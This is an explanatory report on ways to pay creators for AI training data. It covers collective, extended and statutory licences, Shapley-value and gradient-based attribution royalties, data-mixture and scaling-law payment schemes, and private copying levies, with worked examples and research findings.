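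Congress has granted narrow antitrust exemptions before. For example, copyright owners may negotiate jointly over the rates for several statutory music licences. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a broader bill, would have let news publishers bargain as a group with the largest online platforms. It cleared a Senate committee in 2022 but did not become law that year. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance on whether an exemption would help.

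A group exempt from antitrust law is a legal cartel, and AI companies would pass part of the higher price on to their customers. A rate court like ASCAP's could cap the price, but it would weaken the group's threat to refuse a licence. Large publishers would probably lead the talks, and authors would get whatever share their contracts gave them. The exemption would do little if higher courts adopt Judge Alsup's view of fair use, because labs could then buy and scan the books of publishers who jointly refused to license them.

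### Extended licences and Spain's attempt

Extended licences come from the Nordic countries, where the state lets a society that represents many authors in a field license the rest of the field too. A single deal then covers both members and people who never joined, which solves the problem of incomplete catalogues. EU law already lets member states set up such schemes where individual permission is typically "onerous and impractical", which describes AI training well. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* reports that the societies preferred this form in the Council's questionnaire.

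Spain was the first EU country to try to introduce extended collective licensing for generative AI. The government published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected strongly. The draft would have let a collecting society license the work of authors who had never joined it, unless they opted out. Developers would have had ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but the draft did not explain how they could do so once they had trained a model on it.

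A radio station must stop playing songs if it stops paying for them, but a lab that stops paying for training data still has the trained model. Retraining a model without one book would cost far more than the book's share of any fee, so an author who opts out after training can only keep her work out of future models. Charging labs a percentage of revenue for as long as the model is in use would at least keep the payments going.

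Extended licences also fit badly with the EU's text-mining exception. A national scheme cannot override that exception, so a developer needs a licence only for works whose owners have opted out of mining. Those owners are the most likely to object to an extended licence, and they would have to opt out a second time to escape it. Each national scheme would also apply only within its own country, and a lab that had already bought a direct licence from a publisher might have to pay again for the same works. An EU-wide law could solve some of these problems, but nobody has proposed one in detail.

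### Statutory licences and India's proposal

The United States has had a statutory licence for songs since 1909, when Congress feared that one company would monopolise music for player pianos. Its modern version lets any streaming or download service use any song already released. The MLC's *Annual Report 2025* explains that the Music Modernization Act of 2018 created the present blanket licence and that the collective passes on the royalties every month at no cost to its members. A panel of three judges at the Library of Congress sets the rate, and the headline rate is currently a little over 15% of a service's revenue. Songwriters can argue before the panel for a higher rate, but they cannot withdraw their songs.

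India has come closest to proposing the same for AI. On December 8, 2025, its industry department published a working paper in which an eight-member committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence. The licence would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed if they paid royalties set under the statute, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. The committee rejected both free text mining, which technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured, according to the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

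Rights holders could not opt out. According to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), a critical analysis on the Indian intellectual-property blog SpicyIP, a central body would handle the royalties and pay them through existing copyright societies, and only owners who registered their works would receive anything. The registration rule makes the payments manageable, but a poet who had never heard of the register would lose the right to refuse and receive nothing in exchange.

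The proposal has since stalled. The committee promised a second paper within two months but had not prepared one by early October 2026, eight months after the deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, on July 24, 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge found the training lawful on a first view, as fair dealing under existing law. He also thought it "economically unviable" to build a language model that needed licences from many sources.

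The ruling is provisional and rests on the facts of one case, but it weakens the creators' position in the political debate. If Indian law already lets developers train on creators' work for free, a mandatory licence would not deprive creators of anything they could otherwise sell, but developers will resist it as a new charge. The judge's practical worry about many separate licences also supports the committee's plan, since a single blanket licence would replace them.

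The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, is a further obstacle. It lets a country limit authors' control of copying only in certain special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author. Wolters Kluwer argues that a licence over nearly everything developers can put in a training set may be too broad to count as a special case. A licence covering only the copying done in training would be more likely to qualify, but developers could still be liable whenever a model reproduced a passage word for word, so they would need other permissions too. Adequate payment can help to satisfy these conditions, and some existing exceptions, such as those for private copying, already cover huge numbers of works. Countries therefore have some room to act, but a scheme that denied every author the right to refuse would face a legal challenge.

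### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament came close to recommending a flat charge on AI companies but then rejected the idea. Voss, a German conservative, was the rapporteur and wrote the *Draft Report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) for other members to amend. He suggested an interim fee of 5 to 7% of generative AI companies' global revenue, according to Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*.

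That fee would have cost OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $5.4 billion to $7.6 billion a year, based on their third-quarter 2026 revenue. The lower figure is more than a third of what all of CISAC's societies collected worldwide in 2024 for every kind of creative work.

The resolution that members adopted on March 10, 2026 no longer included the fee. It passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The European Parliament (2026) opposed any framework that would give AI companies a global training licence for a flat-rate payment. It wanted rights holders or their representatives to negotiate prices in good faith and insisted that they remain free to refuse. Many rights holders see a flat fee as a way for AI companies to pay to avoid asking permission.

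Members backed voluntary collective licences for each sector, accessible to individual creators and small firms, and proposed that the EU's intellectual property office support the process. For the press they went further and suggested a presumption that a society manages AI rights on behalf of publishers and journalists, who could still choose to license individually. This resembles an extended licence but would cover only news. Members also asked the European Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses, and to propose a presumption that companies that fail to disclose their training data have used protected works.

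The resolution is not binding. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission, which can propose EU laws, promised to explore new measures that would make licences easier to conclude, but it did not commit to a particular scheme. It is preparing a review of the 2019 directive, and the pending Court of Justice case could change how much freedom the text-mining exception gives AI companies.

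### Whether the music model fits text

Sag, who teaches at Emory University, thinks an ASCAP for language models would fail. He declares no conflicts of interest and has argued elsewhere that training should generally count as fair use. His first objection is that training requires too much text. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens, and the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to publish that many. The publishers large enough to be worth negotiating with do not own enough text between them, and most of the rest belongs to people who do not manage their rights.

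Sag's second objection is that a training society would have no equivalent of play counts. Current methods cannot reliably trace a model's answers to particular works, so the royalty formula above would lack a value for w, the measure of how much each work was used. He expects the society to fall back on equal shares for everyone with a claim, including people who wrote a single social media post. Those shares would be too small to be worth sending, so only large rights holders, who already have deals, would receive anything. He compares the result to a tax.

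His conclusion depends on how much the society collects and how many people have a claim. If it received 5% of the two labs' revenue, or $5.4 billion a year, and split it among a billion people who have posted something online, each would get $5.40 before costs. That is more than ASCAP's $1 minimum for a bank deposit, but checking a billion identities across two hundred countries could easily use it up, which makes the scheme impractical. Splitting the same money among a million professional authors would give each $5,400, and that scheme looks like an ordinary collecting society.

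The publishers' side prefers the second. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton (2025) considers only professional works and calls the difficulty of licensing the whole internet a "red herring". He is a former deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers but writes in a personal capacity. The association has about 110 members, and a licence with one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. For news, he calculates that licences with fifteen large groups would cover 10% to 13% of the web addresses in three versions of a well-known AI training dataset.

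Stratton also suggests that AI companies have a reason to call licensing impossible. When US courts decide whether a use is fair, they weigh its effect on the market for the work, so a working market for training licences would count against the companies. He argues that some have relabelled licences as access agreements, perhaps for that reason. Sag reads the same deals differently. He thinks Google and OpenAI were paying Reddit for reliable access to the data, because Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts. Both readings are plausible, and few of the contracts are public.

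Huss-Ekerhult is chief executive of IFRRO, the international federation of societies that license copying of text and images, and Baris is a legal counsellor there. IFRRO's members stand to gain from AI licences. The two cite the long record of licensing text. Swedish schools signed the first photocopying licence in 1973, and IFRRO now has more than 160 members in around 90 countries. Societies commonly relied on sample surveys of schools and offices instead of counting every photocopied page, much as ASCAP uses radio airplay to divide the fees from bars.

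Text on the web is harder to cover, but some of it has a registry. VG Wort, Germany's collecting society for writers, lets authors register online articles and embed an invisible counter in them. It uses charges on copying devices to pay a flat sum for each article that enough people read. The scheme covers only writers who sign up and texts above a minimum length, but it shows that a collecting society can pay for web writing without negotiating over each page.

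The two sides largely address different questions. Stratton shows that a lab could license most professional publishing, and Sag shows that this would not supply enough text to train a leading model. At about 100,000 tokens a book, the 190,000 titles in Books3, a pirated collection that several labs used, would make up about 0.13% of Llama 3's training data. The lab would still need the open web, but if the law treated books and web text differently, it could license the books and use the web text for free.

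Copyright law doesn't distinguish between professional and amateur work. A blog post has the same protection as a novel, so a ruling that training on novels requires permission would be hard to confine to professionals. Stratton leaves open how to deal with amateur work and allows that it may need something other than market licences. A legislature could separate the two by limiting payment to registered works, as India's committee proposed and as the registration rule in the Anthropic settlement did in effect. Forum users and bloggers would then receive nothing, even though their writing makes up much of the training data.

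Collective licensing is more likely to work for retrieval than for training. In retrieval, an AI system looks up current web pages while answering a question, and it can log each article it fetches, which gives a collecting society something close to a play count. Sag, who opposes compulsory licences for training, accepts that there is a case for licensing retrieval because the answers may quote or closely paraphrase the source. A news society could divide retrieval fees according to how often each article was fetched. For training, it would have to pay by the work, by the word or by some outside measure such as sales, unless someone could measure how much each work had affected the model.

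## Royalties based on measured contribution to a model

Collecting societies divide streaming money by counting plays, but a language model's answer contains nothing equivalent to a play. Data attribution could provide a substitute by scoring each training source for its influence on an output. When a customer paid for an answer or a song, the lab would divide a royalty among contributors in proportion to their scores. Unlike a flat fee, these royalties would grow with the lab's sales.

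### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The most direct way to measure a source's contribution is to train the model again without it and see how much worse the new model is. If v(S) is the value of a model trained on a set of sources S, and N is the full set, the leave-one-out value of source i is v(N) − v(N without i).

Leave-one-out valuation goes wrong when sources overlap. Suppose A and B are newspapers that print nearly the same agency reports, and C is a small medical journal. A model trained on either newspaper is worth $60, and adding the other newspaper doesn't raise its value. A model trained on C alone is worth $20, and one trained on C with either or both newspapers is worth $80. If the lab drops A from the full set, the model is still worth $80 because B remains, so A's leave-one-out value is zero. B's is also zero, and C's is $20. The newspapers get nothing, although losing both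 would cost the lab $60.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a source's average contribution across all the orders in which the sources could be added.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $20 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $20 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $20 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $20 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $0 | $20 |
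| C, B, A | $0 | $60 | $20 |
| Average | $30 | $30 | $20 |

The newspapers now share the $60 between them, and the payments add up to the full $80. For n sources, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out source i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the empty set has a weight of 1/3 and the set containing only C has a weight of 1/6. A adds $60 to each of these sets and nothing to sets that contain B, so its value is $20 + $10 = $30.

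Shapley's rule is the only one with all four of the following properties, which most people would want. The payments add up to the total value. Two sources that always add the same amount get the same payment. A source that never adds anything gets nothing. A source's payment for two outputs together equals the sum of its payments for each.

Those properties do not stop cheating. If A's owner submits a second copy of the newspaper under another name, three near-identical sources share the $60. A's owner collects two of the three shares, or $40, and B's payment falls to $20.

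The example also credits the whole $80 to data and nothing to the lab's computers and engineers. *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026) describes using the same method to separate what developers add from what the public and the training data add. If the lab joins the example as a fourth player, without whom the data earns nothing, its Shapley value is $50, and A, B and C get $10 each. The newspapers lose more than the journal because the lab can replace either one with the other. With a million interchangeable forum posts, the lab would keep all but about a millionth of the value that it and the posts create together, so a formula designed to be fair would pay contributors about as little as the market does.

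### A royalty share for each output

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed a royalty on AI outputs based on the Shapley value. One of them, Boaz Barak, also worked at OpenAI at the time. They leave the AI lab out of the calculation and say only that it could reasonably keep part of the revenue. An earlier proposal used another attribution method to share revenue from AI-generated music.

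To apply the formula, they needed a value for each set of sources. They use

v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

Here x is the output the customer received, p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on the sources in S would produce it, and p_∅(x) is the same probability for a model trained only on public-domain material. In base 2, sources that make the output eight times as likely have a value of 3. Each owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the total, with negative values set to zero. If a customer paid a dollar and the lab passed on 20 cents, the two newspapers in the example above would get 7.5 cents each and the journal 5 cents.

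They tested this using the work of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They trained an image model on a large art collection that excluded all four painters, then trained it further on different combinations of their work. The painter whose style a picture most resembled got the largest share, and the royalty for pictures that blended styles was split between the painters concerned.

They ran a similar test on a 410-million-parameter language model. For text in the style of medical abstracts, two collections of medical papers scored highest and Wikipedia contributed a little. The proceedings of the European Parliament, which include a lot of foreign-language text, had a negative value.

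When a picture was unrelated to any of the four painters, Wang and colleagues' formula gave them nearly equal shares. Because the formula always divides the whole royalty, all four would be paid for a picture to which they had contributed nothing. Wang and colleagues present the near-equal shares as a safeguard against lopsided payments, but the scheme also needs a rule that reduces the royalty when the paid sources contributed little.

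They expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, because a small source's share would be tiny and hard to measure accurately. They also assume owners are honest, and they do not settle how to stop someone from padding a collection with AI-generated images.

### Why large models need estimates

With n sources there are 2^n possible sets, and calculating exact Shapley values requires a model for each set. Four painters would require 16 models, and 30 sources more than a billion. For the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement, the number of models has about 145,000 digits. Sampling random orders in which to add the sources reduces the work, but each order still requires repeated training. *ANML* (2026), a paper on a different way of weighting data, concludes that such approximations still require a lot of computation for large-scale training.

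One shortcut is to measure contributions on a much smaller model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a simple statistical classifier as a stand-in for a language model. This assumes that the ranking of sources stays the same when the model changes, which the researchers warn is not guaranteed. Another method avoids retraining by calculating Shapley values during training, but the lab has to run it then, so it cannot divide royalties for models that already exist.

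Attribution is easier for retrieved pages than for training data. If an answer draws on five articles, generating 32 versions of it is enough to test every combination of them, without training a model. Parallel, a start-up that builds a search engine for AI agents, recently launched a payment scheme called Index. *Compensation Design* (2026) reports that Index aims to pay publishers and independent creators according to estimated Shapley values.

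For training data, most researchers use gradients instead. A gradient is the list g_t in the training formula, which records how the model's error on one text changes with each parameter. Software can calculate the same list for an output that the model has already produced. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the text also made the output more likely. One small training step on text z reduces the error on output h by roughly

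η × (g_z · g_h)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If a model has only two parameters and an output's gradient is (1, 2), a novel with gradient (2, 3) scores 2 + 6 = 8. A cookbook with gradient (2, −1) scores 2 − 2 = 0 and gets no credit.

A large model has billions of parameters, so storing a full gradient for every training passage is impractical. TRAK, a method MIT researchers published in 2023, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by mixing its entries at random. LoGra, a later method for large language models, compresses the gradients while computing them, so it never has to produce the full ones. Both also give less weight to gradient directions that most texts share, and neither requires retraining the model for each source.

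These faster methods are less accurate because they estimate how a small change would affect the finished model, whereas training is a long series of steps that depend on one another. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings that the scores vary with the random starting parameters and that texts seen early and late in training have an outsized effect. Passages with unusually large gradients can also dominate the scores.

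Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call data attribution "still largely unsolved" and add that any solution requires disclosure of training data, which commercial AI services do not provide. They also question how much attribution is needed to pay creators. A blanket licence could meet some creators' financial needs without tracing how their work was used, but a writer who wants to build a reputation needs credit for particular work.

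### Royalties or fixed fees for musicians

Attribution scores are noisy, so a royalty based on them makes musicians' pay depend partly on chance. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a payment should depend on the scores. Music companies are already interested in the question. The streaming service Deezer has reported that 44% of newly uploaded tracks are AI-generated.

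In their model, a platform pays each musician or label for a whole catalogue rather than for individual songs. The payment is

w = f + ρ × â × π

Here f is a fixed fee, ρ is the royalty rate, â is the catalogue's measured contribution and π is the platform's revenue for the period. The key quantity is how well the measured contribution â tracks the true contribution a*, which they call informativeness:

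I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

The value I is 1 when the measurement is perfect and 0 when it is pure noise. The recommended royalty rate is I/α, limited to between 0 and 1, where α is how strongly the musician dislikes unpredictable income. For a musician with α = 2, the rate is 0.45 if I is 0.9 and 0.05 if I is 0.1. The fixed fee provides whatever else the musician needs to sign. More precise attribution therefore favours royalties over fixed fees.

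Even with perfect attribution, a platform that cares only about profit would choose a fixed fee, because musicians want extra pay for bearing the risk of a royalty. Zhang and colleagues get their recommended rate by adding a second goal, that payments should follow contributions, and they describe it as a benchmark rather than what the platform would choose. A regulator or collecting society would therefore have to insist on royalties. Competition would not remove that need, because a platform gains from better attribution only once its measurements become the most precise in the market.

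The fixed fee is not generous either, because it only has to match what the musician could earn by refusing. As more catalogues are licensed, AI music takes more of the market and a musician who refuses earns less, so the fee can fall.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well current attribution methods work. They trained an audio model on 22 catalogues and retrained it without each catalogue to find the true contributions. For nearly all of the creators, the noise in the estimates made a fixed fee the better contract. Higher scores went with lower true contributions (negative informativeness) for 6 of the 22 catalogues under the EKFAC method and for 3 under D-TRAK. Two methods could rank musicians similarly and still give scores that differed by orders of magnitude, which matters when the scores set the payments. A second test, on a model of written melodies and harmonies with 100 catalogues,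 found that TRAK and LoGra were also too noisy to justify royalties.

The study tests attribution methods against leave-one-out values, so it has the flaw described above. Two musicians with nearly identical styles would each appear to contribute almost nothing, and a method that sensibly split the credit between them would look wrong. The findings are therefore strong evidence that current methods give different results from retraining, but weaker evidence about how much each contributor deserves.

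### How a lab could lower its own bill

Even precise scores could fail if the lab can influence them. Keating and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested what happens when a company follows the rules of payment by attribution but wants to pay less. They note that researchers, attribution companies and collecting societies all now promote this kind of payment.

They used NanoGPT, a very small language model with about 11 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time. They trained it on the 20 most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of public-domain texts. For the experiment, they treated 15 of the books as belonging to authors who were owed payment and the other 5 as free for the company to use. They repeated the test with five different divisions of the books.

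The model then continued 200 excerpts, 10 from each book. At five points in each continuation, an independent attributor scored every training passage and split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring passages. Money credited to the five free books stayed with the company. Before any manipulation, the 15 authors received 72 cents of each dollar, close to the 75 cents they would have received from an equal split by title.

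The company never saw the scores and did not know which method the attributor used. It relied on a weakness of gradients. When a model already predicts a passage well, little error is left to correct, so the gradient is small and the score tends to be low. Further training on the authors' books should therefore lower those books' scores. Unlearning, which is training in reverse to make a text less likely, should raise the scores of the free books.

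The researchers also checked whether the model kept what it had gained from the authors. They measured how often it correctly predicted the next character in unseen passages from the authors' books, and asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which book each continuation resembled.

| Treatment | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra | Next character correct | Book identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
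| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Further training on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Further training plus weak unlearning of the free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Further training plus stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

Further training alone cut the authors' share by about 9% under TRAK and 7% under LoGra. The share fell to 26 cents only when unlearning was added, and the worst-hit author's payment under TRAK then fell from 13 cents to about 1 cent. In a separate model trained only on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, similar treatment cut George Lucas's share for text about Luke and the Death Star from 45 cents to 10 cents.

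The authors' style became easier to recognise, but accuracy on their books fell by more than a quarter under the strongest treatment. No company would damage a product that badly just to save on royalties. Keating and colleagues suspect that the model fitted the training passages too closely to do well on new ones. The milder treatments are more worrying, because they lowered accuracy less and still reduced the payments.

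Unlearning would also be harder than further training to pass off as routine. Labs have good reasons to remove dangerous or infringing material from a model, but few to remove *Moby-Dick*, which anyone can use for free. An auditor who could inspect the training records might notice the unlearning.

This preliminary workshop paper covers two attribution methods on a model thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, using only English-language books and scripts. The researchers do not argue that every such scheme must fail, and they plan to test models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. The LoGra results suggest that some methods are much harder to manipulate than others.

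Contributors could cheat too. Keating and colleagues cite research showing that a data supplier can earn more by submitting text that the model predicts badly, because such text produces large gradients. *ANML* points out that a deliberately corrupted sample still gets a positive Shapley value if it reduces the training error.

### Dividing the money by kind of source

Paying royalties may not require a score for every book. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez argue that labs already produce the two figures needed to pay contributors: the data mixture, which shows how to divide the money among kinds of source, and scaling laws, which show how much of a model's value is due to data.

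The data mixture is the proportions in which a lab blends different kinds of text. OpenAI published the mixture for GPT-3, its 2020 model:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of mixture | Share per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 410 billion | 60% | 0.15% |
| Pages that Reddit users had linked to | 19 billion | 22% | 1.16% |
| Books | 67 billion | 16% | 0.24% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 1% |

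OpenAI trained the model more often on sources it considered better. Training covered Wikipedia about three times but less than half of the ordinary web pages. If contributors shared $100 million in proportion to how much of the training text came from each source, Wikipedia's contributors would get about $3 million and those of the ordinary web pages $60 million. Per word, Wikipedia's contributors would earn nearly seven times as much.

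A scaling law predicts how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. The best-known version, from DeepMind researchers in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the error on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from many small training runs, then use the formula to forecast the error of a large one, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes. The published value of b is about 0.28, so doubling the data reduces the last term by about 18%.

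The method is cheap and does not require tracing outputs to individual works. Anthropic considered something similar in its first year. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), from RadicalxChange, a group Weyl founded that campaigns for new forms of shared ownership, describes an internal Anthropic memo from 2021 that became public in the Bartz lawsuit. The memo proposed data equity, which would give the people who supplied a model's training data a share of its ownership in proportion to what they contributed. Chief executive Dario Amodei and two colleagues wrote notes in its margins.

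No AI company has built a scheme like this. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) quotes Amodei's worry that such a scheme might fail because of "collective action problems". A lab that pays for data has higher costs than rivals that train on the same text for free.

It is hard to work out from a scaling law how much of a model's performance is due to data. One simple method compares how much 1% more data and 1% more parameters would each reduce the error. But training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a lab with a fixed computing budget can trade one for the other until the two effects are equal. The method therefore gives data half the credit in any well-planned training run, regardless of the quality of the data.

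Many labs train smaller models on more text than this because smaller models are cheaper to run. Data's share then falls below half. Processing the extra text also takes more computing, so even that share is not due to data alone. Weyl and Castro Fernandez combine scaling laws with economic theory. A better formula might avoid these problems, but it would still have to separate the text's contribution from that of the computers that process it.

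The standard laws also ignore quality, since they measure data only by its size and treat all samples as equal (*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, 2026). A lower error also doesn't translate directly into revenue. A different approach is to estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the data from scratch. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates this for 64 models at 10 to 1,000 times what the models cost to train. This measures the labour behind the text, but much of it is text no lab would pay anyone to write.

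Royalties based on a source's share of the training mixture can badly underpay a small source that the model cannot do without. Suppose a lab has 100 million tokens of good Icelandic text and trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. If the Icelandic text is used once in training, its writers' share of a $100 million pool would be about $670, although the model could not write Icelandic without them. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that labs can usefully repeat scarce text 15 to 20 times. At 20 repetitions the writers would get about $13,000, so their payment depends heavily on a technical choice that the lab makes for other reasons.

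A lab adjusts its training mixture until another token from one source helps the model about as much as another token from any other. A source's share of the mixture therefore reflects how much of it the lab wants to use, not how much worse the model would be without it. A leave-one-out test for each kind of source would measure that loss, but would require some extra training runs.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, also study cases where combining two kinds of text has effects that neither has alone, such as computer code improving a model's mathematics. Nothing in the mixture determines whether the programmers or the mathematicians should get the credit. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes some scaling laws in which the mixture also changes how much a model gains from more data. In that case,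 how much is due to data cannot be decided separately from how to divide it among contributors.

The mixture covers mainly the early stages of training. The doctors who write expert answers for later stages supply relatively few tokens, so they would need separate payment. The method also measures contributions only by kind of source, so if books earned $10 million, someone would still have to divide it among authors, probably by title or by word.

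**Manipulation.** Labs choose their own training mixture, and they would choose differently if their royalty bills depended on it. A lab could use less journalism and more AI-generated text. If the model that wrote the text had learned from the same journalism, the lab would keep much of the benefit while the journalists lost their payment. The mixture would also become a less reliable guide to what the data is worth.

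An auditor could check a lab's data mixture by estimating which mixture the lab would have chosen if all data were free. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* provides a possible method, which uses a few small training runs to predict how well larger models would do with untried mixtures. But the best mixture depends on the task, so the auditor and the lab would have to agree on what the model is for. The lab would also know more than anyone else about the data's quality. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, argue that developers can test data by running experiments, while data holders see only rough signals of its quality.

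Much of the incentive to manipulate measurements comes from the rules of the royalty pool, whichever method divides it. In the Dartmouth experiment, the company kept all the money credited to a free book. If a lab owed a fixed percentage of its revenue, shared only among paid sources, it would save nothing by shifting credit to free books or synthetic text. It could still steer money from one contributor to another, such as a publisher it partly owned, but the total it owed would not depend on measurements it can influence.

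## Levies and data dividends: charging for data without pricing each work

Home taping raised a problem for copyright law much like the one AI training raises now. By the early 1960s people were copying records and radio broadcasts onto tape at home, and no collecting society could count the copies. West Germany responded in 1965 with a private copying levy. A levy is a charge on a product or on revenue that doesn't have to be linked to particular works. The law let people tape music for their own use, tape recorder makers paid a charge on each machine, and collecting societies divided the money.

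### How private copying levies work

Since 2001, EU law has let member states permit private copying only if rights holders receive "fair compensation". Most states provide it through a levy on phones, memory cards and other storage. In France, the levy on a new high-storage phone has been about €14. Other countries set different rates and divide the money differently.

| Country | What the levy falls on | How societies split the music money | Share for cultural or social funds |
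|---|---|---|---|
| United States, since 1992 | 2% of the price of digital audio recorders, 3% of the price of blank digital tapes and discs | Two-thirds to recordings, one-third to songs | None |
| France | A fixed sum that rises with storage capacity | Half to authors, a quarter to performers, a quarter to producers | 25% |
| Austria | A fixed sum for each device or storage medium | By each society's own rules | 50% |

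Nobody keeps a record of home copies, so the societies use sales, airplay and surveys as proxies. As a result, a songwriter whose fans copied nothing can collect money because the radio plays her songs, and a customer pays the levy even on a memory card used only for family photographs. The cultural share goes to festivals, concerts, training and support for artists in hardship. Amazon refused to pay the Austrian levy partly because half the money never reached individual rights holders. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that a country may spend levy money this way, as long as the funds actually benefit the people owed compensation and do not discriminate among them.

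Changes in technology and policy have weakened levies. In 1999 a US appeals court held that an early MP3 player, the Rio, fell outside the 1992 law because it copied files from a computer's hard drive. Listeners moved to computers and then to phones, and the American levy soon raised very little. Spain abolished its levy and from 2012 paid rights holders from the state budget, which cut their compensation from about €115 million a year to about €5 million. The Court of Justice rejected the Spanish scheme in 2016 because it did not ensure that the people who made the copies bore the cost.

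### A levy on AI services, paid to authors

Copyright scholars have proposed something similar for AI. Senftleben (2023), in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, preferred a general levy on generative AI providers over a payment for each use of a work in training. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, would let anyone train freely and charge companies the levy once they put a product on the market. He expects the EU's current rules to impede AI development, and perhaps thwart it, because developers have to respect opt-outs, disclose their sources and pay for licences before they know whether a model will earn anything.

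Jotwell, which publishes scholars' reviews of legal research, describes the levy as a payment fixed by statute and based on the literary and artistic output of AI systems. A statutory licence for training instead pays for the copying that training involves. The difference matters because a lab can train its model in another country but has to sell it where the customers are. Collecting societies would pass the levy money on to creators. In a version for journalism, newspapers and broadcasters that used AI in place of reporters would also pay.

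Senftleben would pay authors mainly because AI companies learned from human work and now sell a substitute for it. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, would also pay creators whose works no lab ever used, because they face the same competition. Nobody would need to prove what was in the training data, so the illustrator whose customers now ask an image model for her style would qualify even if none of her pictures had been copied.

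If authors are paid because they lose business to AI, though, it is harder to explain why call-centre workers should not be paid too. Senftleben answers that art has a special value to society. He thinks artists expose what is wrong with the present and prepare people for change, which AI cannot do because it does not live under the conditions it describes. Human artists also start new movements, while AI systems have trouble breaking away from the work they learned from.

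These are good reasons to support new art, but they fit badly with the usual way of dividing a levy. If a collecting society splits the money by past sales, most of it goes to established artists, who are the least likely to stop working without it. The French rule that reserves a quarter of the money for festivals and training comes closer to what Senftleben's argument supports.

Drexl adds that labs need a supply of new human work, since models trained on too little of it may hallucinate more or even collapse. If he is right, labs benefit from keeping writers in business, but each would rather its competitors paid. A compulsory levy would make them all pay. He also suggests a separate citizens' levy for journalism, modelled on the German broadcasting contribution. Voters would decide each year which publishers received the money, and a publisher would have to meet quality standards and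 spend a minimum share of its costs on journalists' pay.

### Wikipedia editors, programmers and forum users

Collecting societies pay their members, and most people whose writing trained language models don't belong to one. An essay on the digital-policy site Bot Populi judges any levy mainly by whether it pays people outside these societies. It argues that if the money flows only through copyright bodies, it moves from one part of the commercial information business to another, and open-access researchers, Wikipedia and ordinary web users get nothing.

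Most of these people have legal rights. A Wikipedia editor or an open-source programmer usually owns the copyright in what she writes and has licensed it for anyone to reuse on certain conditions. A forum user typically owns her posts too. They go unpaid because no organisation collects for them, and because tracing a billion small contributions would cost more than the payments were worth.

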